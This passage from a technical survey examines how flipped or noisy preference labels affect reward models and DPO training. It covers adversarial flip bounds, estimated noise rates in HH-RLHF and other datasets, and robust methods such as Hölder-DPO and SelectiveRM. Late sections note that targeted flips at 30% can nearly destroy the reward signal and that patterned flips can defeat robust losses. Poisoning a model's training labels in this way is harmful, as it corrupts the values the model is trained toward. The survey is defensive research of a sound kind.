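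A flip does the most damage when v points in a direction the learner has rarely explored, because few other labels counteract it. Ni and Lai therefore give such comparisons less weight. They set the weight before the label arrives, so the adversary cannot influence it through that label. The lower weight limits the effect of each flip, and the learner widens its margin of error to allow for C flips.

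Linear growth in C is unavoidable. Suppose the learner must determine whether a sequence is better or worse than the reference by 1. An honest annotator picks the better one 73% of the time. The adversary can reduce this to 50% by flipping about 23 labels per 100 comparisons, so with 100 flips it can force the learner to guess for about 430 rounds. This argument does not prove that the factor d/(cq) is necessary. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) reports a lower bound for a related problem, in which rankings of a user's goals are corrupted, and an estimator that is nearly optimal when the corruption is sparse.

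### Rewards that are not linear

All the guarantees against adversarial flips in this section assume rewards that are linear in fixed features. A table of rewards is a special case, with one feature for each entry. Real reward models are neural networks whose features change during training. A flip still raises an example's loss by the current reward difference, but the resulting change in the gradient depends on the network's current weights instead of being a fixed vector v, so the learner cannot compute it in advance. The loss is also not convex in the weights, so a limit on the change in the gradient does not limit how far the flips can move the trained weights.

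Chowdhury and colleagues do state a bound for neural networks with random flips, but one of its terms does not vanish as n grows. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, use trimmed maximum likelihood when several agents learn at once and an adversary may replace whole comparisons. Their error is nearly proportional to ε with full coverage and of order √ε with weaker coverage. They assume linear rewards in both cases, partly because they know of no corruption-robust maximum likelihood method beyond generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression.

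## What flipped labels do to trained reward models

Reward models are neural networks trained on human choices with an unknown error rate. Researchers have studied how false labels affect these models mainly by swapping labels at random, a much weaker attack than the adversarial corruption in the theory.

### How noisy the data are

The most studied dataset is HH-RLHF, in which annotators chose between two chatbot answers. Its creators agreed with their annotators on only about 63% of comparisons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to judge pairs from the same dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time.

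If two raters make independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement means that each is wrong about a quarter of the time. Wu infers a lower error rate of 10–15%, which would require the researchers to be wrong about a third of the time. The disagreement could also have arisen without any mistakes, because two honest annotators in the Bradley-Terry model agree only 63% of the time if the rewards differ by about 1.1.

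Automatic estimates differ even more. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) estimates that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are false. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable label errors. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in Stanford Human Preferences.

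The figure for HH-RLHF is probably too high. It covers 321,600 examples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so each answer seems to count as a separate example labeled "chosen" or "rejected". An average answer can have either label, depending on the answer it was paired with, and a model given only one of the two cannot reliably predict which.

Annotators sometimes disagree without any of them making an error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls a disagreement noise if it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and signal if annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed examples from each of two datasets and traced many of them to taste, formatting, or different views on when and how a chatbot should refuse. Such examples have no single true label, so a flip rate cannot describe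 them.

Real errors can also be systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors unrelated to the content would be unlikely to move the averages that far. Software bugs can also corrupt labels. Wu reports that correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

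Wu had 50 workers each judge 20 pairs of answers. After four of each worker's choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Workers failed to object in 91% of these 200 trials. This suggests that many of the preferences behind the labels are weak, but it does not show that recorded labels are wrong, because an annotation platform stores the original click.

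### Swapping labels at known rates

Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels. One was DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder with 86 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-2-2B, a decoder with two billion. Training used the usual logistic loss and one pass over the data. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

The reward margin is the average reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. According to a curve fitted to the results, the margin falls to half its original size at a swap rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward, changes much less. The table gives the smaller model's results.

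| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently than without swaps | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 0.15 |

In theory, margins shrink as more labels are swapped. If a model fits randomly swapped labels perfectly, a reward difference of 2.7 falls by half at a swap rate of about 16%, and a very small difference does so at 25%. The smaller model's result is therefore unsurprising, but the larger model's 32.6% is higher than a perfect fit could produce. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but there are other possible explanations. The experiment included no swap rates between 30% and 50%, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Also, after a single pass, the margins may not have reached their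 full size even on clean labels.

A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, because halving all rewards leaves every ranking unchanged. The changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs, yet its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6% of the pairs must have gone from agreeing with the test label to disagreeing, and about 5% the other way. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between training runs, but the small drop in accuracy is not evidence of that.

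Noise in the test labels makes the measured drop in accuracy smaller than the real one. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, measured accuracy changes by only half as much as true accuracy, so the 4.5-point drop at 30% swaps would correspond to a real drop of 9 points.

The model also relied more on length as the labels got worse. With 50% of the labels swapped, they contained no information. The ordinary correlation between reward and length fell because the rewards were all close to zero, but the rank correlation reached 0.39. Random labels cannot teach a preference for length, so this preference probably came from the network's earlier training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a related problem in which reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format.

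To test the models in use, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, let each reward model pick the best of N answers, and scored the picks with a reward model trained without swaps. The improvement over a random answer fell from 0.335 without swaps to about zero with 50% of labels swapped. The scores that each corrupted model gave its own picks still rose with N, as they would for any reward model, because the highest of N scores cannot fall as N grows. A developer who saw only those scores could mistake the rise for progress. The scoring model had also learned from HH-RLHF, so the test measures agreement with the original labels, including their errors.

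Swaps are easier to detect with a clean model for comparison, but developers rarely have a model they know to be clean. A standard statistical test comparing the two models' predictions detected 10% swaps in 64% of cases and 20% swaps every time.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar tolerance of random noise in a larger reward model, which had eight billion parameters and was trained on graded preferences. The model's benchmark scores fell gradually as random labels replaced real ones. Systematic shifts in the grades had little effect, and average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 without noise.

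### Labels drawn from a known reward

Researchers can avoid noisy test labels by using a strong reward model in place of annotators. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter "gold" model for this. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, had each one pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt, and scored the picks with the gold model. In the noiseless version, the training labels always favored the answer with the higher gold reward. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

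Their theory predicts that the achievable reward grows like √log n, where n is the number of comparisons, provided the policy may move far enough from its starting point. With n comparisons, a learner has information about at most 2n answers, and the best of m independent Gaussian rewards lies only about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. If the gain is proportional to √log n, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. Noise doesn't change the upper bound, but it lowers the constant in the guaranteed gain.

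This curve fits the experimental results well. For the model with 0.6 billion parameters, it explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain without noise and 95.1% with noise. For the model with 1.7 billion, it explained 98.9% and 96.3%. Aouad and colleagues fitted the curve's height and slope separately in each case, so these percentages measure only how well its shape fits, not whether noise changed the reward. They also used the gold model to choose the best N, which a developer with only noisy labels could not do.

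None of the labels behind the 33.6% error rate is flipped in the previous section's sense, because honest Bradley-Terry annotators would produce the same data. The labels that favor the worse answer are mostly on close comparisons, where that answer is only slightly worse. Honest annotators would have a 33.6% error rate if the rewards in every pair differed by about 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that learning tolerates honest randomness, but it does not show that a third of the labels can be false without harm.

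### Hölder-DPO

As before, t is the reward of the answer labeled as better minus the reward of the other answer, and p(t) is the Bradley-Terry probability of that label. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the gradient of a label's loss with respect to t has size 1 − p(t). This is 0.5 at t = 0 and 0.98 at t = −4, so the labels that most contradict the model have the most influence.

Fujisawa and colleagues want this influence to vanish for extreme contradictions, a property that statisticians call redescending. Their method, Hölder-DPO, minimizes the average of

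γ · p(t)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ) · p(t)^γ,

with γ = 2 as the default. The pull is then 6p(t)²(1 − p(t))², which is 0.375 at t = 0 but only 0.002 at t = −4. The loss is a smoothed count of mistakes, much like the non-convex loss that Diakonikolas and colleagues used for halfspaces, and it too is not convex.

Their statement that no earlier version of DPO is redescending seems to be wrong for Dr. DPO (distributionally robust DPO), one of the methods they compare with. Minimizing its loss, as they write it, maximizes the average of p(t)^(1/b) for some constant b > 0, and a strongly contradicted label has almost no influence on that average either.

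Vanishing influence causes a problem when honest labels are random. At γ = 2, a label for an answer and a label against it have equal and opposite effects whatever t is, so training always moves toward the majority's preference. If 73% of honest annotators prefer one answer, DPO settles at a reward difference of 1, while the Hölder-DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that a flipped label has almost no probability under the true rewards, but at a difference of 1 its probability is 27%.

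The first experiment was close to this ideal. The task was to write positive movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier labeled the training pairs without randomness. Fujisawa and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different scores and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO achieved the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose.

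A harder test flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers marked as preferred in the dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer.

| Method | 8-billion-parameter model | 12-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Corrected loss for random flips | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
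| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the corrected loss is consistent when labels are flipped at random at a known rate. Although the flips here were random, the corrected loss did slightly worse than plain DPO.

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of flipped labels. Its estimates were nearly perfect on a cleaned-up version of HH-RLHF, but on the movie reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped, the estimate was only 24% at the default setting. Raising γ to 8 increased it to 44%. The 25% estimate for the original HH-RLHF used the default setting, so it could be well below the true share.

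Other comparisons also favor robust losses when flips are random. In one setting of *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), raising the flip rate from 0% to 40% reduced DPO's win rate against the starting model from 85.4% to 69.8%, and Dr. DPO's from 88.2% to 81.6%. In another setting, Dr. DPO led DPO by almost 15 points with no added flips, so resistance to added flips can't explain all of its advantage. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), the robust variants did better than the baseline at high noise but slightly worse at low noise.

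### Removing suspect labels before training

A developer can also clean the data and then use an ordinary loss. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the comparisons in HH-RLHF that Hölder-DPO had flagged, every method improved. DPO trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. For each method, they trained a model with DPO on the cleaned data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The best method overall removed a comparison when most of six reward models gave the higher score to the answer labeled worse. This raised the average score on all four datasets, for example from 6.3 to 8.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 4.1 to 4.3 on UltraFeedback.

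Reversing the same labels instead of removing them lowered the score on PKU-SafeRLHF to 3.2. This is consistent with many of the rejected labels being honest choices on close comparisons, since reversing a true label adds a false one to the data instead of only losing the true one.

### Matching labels by optimal transport

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, removes suspect labels during training. It uses single answers labeled good or bad rather than comparisons between answers. It assumes that similar answers should have similar labels, and measures similarity by the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each prompt and answer.

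In each step, SelectiveRM matches observed labels to the model's predictions. The penalty for matching answer i's label to the prediction for answer j is the squared distance between the two answers' embeddings plus the loss of j's prediction measured against i's label. Finding the matching with the smallest total penalty is an optimal transport problem. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data and leaves out the rest in that step. Suppose an answer is labeled bad but the model predicts that all similar answers are good. Its label is likely to stay unmatched, because matching it to the prediction for a similar answer adds a large loss and matching it to the prediction for a dissimilar answer adds a large distance. Ideally, κ equals the share of correct labels, which Cleanlab estimates.

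The main experiment flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives the mean squared error for ordinary training, the best of 15 other methods for noisy labels, and SelectiveRM.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
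| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM improves substantially on ordinary training on two datasets, but only slightly on the best alternative. Most of the improvement comes from leaving labels unmatched. A version that left labels unmatched but didn't use the embeddings in the cost had an error of 0.065 on HelpSteer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM with a seven-billion-parameter language model had an error of 0.066, compared with 0.078 for ordinary training with a model ten times as large.

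Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train chatbots and tested the chatbots on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on one benchmark, from 21.7% to 26.8% on a second, and from 65.8% to 68.4% on a third.

In the reward-model experiments, the language model that produced the embeddings stayed fixed, and only a small network on top of it was trained on the labels. This setup is closer to the theory, which assumes fixed features, than experiments like those of Aouad and colleagues, who trained all parameters. But the small network is not linear, so the bounds on ‖β̂ − β‖ do not apply to it. The method also depends on flipped labels disagreeing with the labels of nearby examples. If an adversary falsifies most labels in one region, the unaltered ones look like the outliers, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge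 that noise that imitates a clean pattern could defeat their method.

### Flips that are not random

The bounds for adversarial flips apply to the worst possible choice of εn labels. Random flips partly cancel, so a model that still performs well with 30% of its labels flipped at random may fail when an adversary chooses a much smaller number to flip. The experiments with random flips therefore can't confirm or refute those bounds.

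Wu also tried targeted swaps, still at a 30% rate but concentrated on particular pairs. One choice of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models. It also made the smaller model rank 40% of test pairs differently than it did without swaps, twice as many as after random swaps. Another choice left most of the signal intact, so the damage can't be predicted well from the fraction of corrupted labels alone.

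Targeted flips can also reverse the ranking of the methods. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that depended on answer length, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, probably because it gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions. If the false labels follow a simple pattern that the model learns early, the correct labels contradict those predictions and get less weight. Hölder-DPO discounts labels in the same way, so it may have the same weakness.

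A method can do better if it accounts for what the flips depend on. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates each comparison's flip probability from features such as length, and these estimates were close to the true probabilities in its experiments. Its method was the most accurate at every flip rate, while the accuracy of all the others fell sharply as flips became more common.

An adversary may flip labels in a pattern the learner did not anticipate. Yang and colleagues remove the comparisons where a flip could do the most damage, and describe their work as the first to design DPO methods against strategically chosen flips. Their guarantee does not cover nonlinear policies, and their tests on those policies are small and preliminary.
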